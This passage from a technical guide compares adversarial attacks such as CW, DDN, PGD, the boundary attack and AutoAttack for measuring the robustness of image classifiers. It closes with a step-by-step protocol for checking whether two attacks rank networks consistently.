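Brendel and colleagues show how a third attack can help when CW's ranking is in doubt. Their attack starts from the closest real picture that the network puts in another class. It moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, then follows the boundary to find a closer point. They ran each attack with five repetitions and a range of settings, and kept the best result for each picture. The table shows median L2 distances for untargeted attacks, with the excess over the boundary attack in brackets. The last column shows how many points higher the measured accuracy was under L-infinity PGD than under the L-infinity version of the boundary attack.

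| Network | CW | DDN | Boundary attack | PGD excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 (182%) | 1.59 (38%) | 1.15 | 11.0 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 (72%) | 1.95 (20%) | 1.62 | 7.0 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 (2%) | 1.07 (0%) | 1.07 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 (4%) | 0.73 (1%) | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet at low resolution, logit pairing | 0.10 (11%) | 0.15 (67%) | 0.09 | 10.8 |
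| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 (8%) | 0.24 (85%) | 0.13 | 14.0 |

(Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training. The ImageNet percentages are rough because the published distances have only two decimals.)

DDN and CW rank the adversarially trained MNIST network and the one with the provable defence in opposite orders. DDN found much smaller distances on both, so a tester with only these two attacks should have preferred its order, which the boundary attack confirmed. On the two ImageNet networks, DDN did worse than CW, and a tester who used DDN instead of CW would have overestimated their robustness by more than half.

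The PGD results can't show which attack ranks the networks more accurately, because they use a different norm from the CW results and a different radius for each network. They do suggest that the two attacks share some weaknesses. Both were nearly as good as the boundary attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but both considerably overestimated the robustness of the adversarially trained MNIST network.

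CW was also sensitive to its learning rate, which controls the size of Adam's steps. A rate ten times too large or too small worsened its results by almost 50%, and rates even further off made it useless. PGD was less sensitive to bad settings, though it also did much worse when its steps were too small.

The boundary attack's results show why a tester shouldn't rely on any attack because of its reputation. Foolbox's version was among the five worst L2 attacks in AttackBench, with a mean optimality of 30.9%. On the undefended network, it used 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently never found a starting point from which to follow the boundary.

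### Does one attack always win?

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2023), looked for a single best attack by taking known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They combined four losses, three ways of weighting pixels, three norms and four optimisers, with a random start and CW's change of variables each optional. This gave 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. For every budget they found the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, and they scored each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of these minimums. No attack achieved the minimum at every budget.

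On MNIST, CW ranked 69th of the 192 L2 attacks by the size of change needed to push accuracy below 1%. The best attack needed changes half as large. In L-infinity, PGD ranked 49th of 192, and the best attack needed changes about a quarter smaller. But these ranks depend on the 1% threshold. DeepFool and FAB, a related attack, lowered accuracy almost immediately but never got it below 1%, so they ranked behind CW despite looking much stronger over most of the curve.

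Sheatsley and colleagues also tested whether attack rankings carry over across settings. On MNIST, the order of the attacks stayed fairly stable within a norm but changed a lot between norms. Across their seven datasets, which include network traffic and malware as well as pictures, attack strength depended on the data, on whether the network had adversarial training, and on how much weight they gave to computing time. An experiment in which CW beats PGD is therefore weak evidence about which ranking to trust for other networks.

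### What robustness leaderboards use

Leaderboards avoid choosing a single attack by running several and counting a picture as robust only if all of them fail. This is the fixed-radius version of the minimum over attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, consists of four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one starting point.
- APGD with a targeted version of the ratio of logit differences, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
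- A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change instead of working within a fixed radius, also for 100 steps and nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 random trials.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. Adjusting the step size removes one cause of the reversals seen with ordinary PGD.

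The AttackBench results show why it helps to combine different attacks. FAB's original code scored 96.8% in L2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network but only 1.4% on the one with obfuscated gradients, where APGD scored 92.8%. A leaderboard based on FAB alone would have made the second network look far too robust.

RobustBench, which ranks networks using AutoAttack, excludes those that behave randomly, have mostly zero gradients or run an optimisation while classifying, because AutoAttack can be unreliable on them. It also lists lower accuracies when someone finds them with another attack. These rules matter because even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a network's accuracy under attack, as extra restarts showed for one network.

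Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. AutoAttack tests only one radius, so it also doesn't replace a comparison of minimum distances.

### Does CW still have a role?

DDN and APGD are now better first choices than CW for measuring L2 distances. With the same number of passes, they come closer to the best known distance on most networks, and they need less tuning. AutoAttack doesn't include CW, but it keeps CW's idea of using differences between logits.

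CW is still useful as a check on other attacks. It beat DDN on two ImageNet networks in tests by Brendel and colleagues, and Foolbox's CW beat Foolbox's PGD on two of the five CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench. When each distance is the smallest found by any of several attacks, adding CW can only make the distances more accurate. Running CW also allows comparisons with the many older papers that report CW distances, if the settings match.

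### Checking agreement on one's own networks

A researcher who wants to know whether PGD can stand in for CW on a particular set of networks can test it directly:

1. **Fix the norm and the pictures.** Run both attacks in L2 on the same 1,000 or so pictures for every network. Count pictures that a network misclassifies from the start as distance 0, or restrict the test to pictures that all the networks get right.
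2. **Measure minimum distances with both attacks.** Give PGD a search over the radius, and give CW a search over $c$ with $\kappa = 0$. Save the distance for every picture and check that the network really misclassifies the result. Count a failure as infinity, never as 0, and use the median so that a few failures don't decide the score.
3. **Check that more steps change nothing.** Repeat both attacks on a sample of pictures with four times as many steps and some new starting points. If the medians fall noticeably or any networks change places, the first run was too short. With no limit on the distance, both attacks should succeed on nearly every picture.
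4. **Calculate the rank correlation and its uncertainty.** Compute tau between the two sets of medians. Then draw 1,000 new samples of pictures with replacement, using the same draw for all networks and both attacks, and recompute the medians and tau each time. The middle 95% of these values gives a bootstrap interval.
5. **Repeat the calculation within each architecture family.** A high correlation overall may come mostly from differences between families.
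6. **Compare the top of the two lists.** Count how many of the top five under PGD are also in the top five under CW. With 100 networks and unrelated rankings, the expected overlap is 5 × 5/100, or 0.25.

The bootstrap interval measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of pictures. To see how much the result depends on the choice of networks, the researcher can leave out one family of networks at a time and recompute tau. Resampling also adds noise to the scores, so the bootstrap values of tau tend to be somewhat lower than the original, especially when many networks have similar distances.

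If the attacks still disagree about the order of some networks, the researcher can add DDN or APGD, take the smallest distance any attack finds for each picture, and rank those networks again. If the order still changes with each new attack, the networks are best reported as tied.

Running both attacks takes a modest amount of time on small images. At the speeds Rony and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a full CW attack on 1,000 images takes about half an hour per network, or ten hours for 20 networks. PGD with 800 gradients per image would take roughly 13 minutes for all 20. On ImageNet, where CW is far slower, it makes more sense to run PGD on every network and CW only on those near the top and a random sample of the rest.
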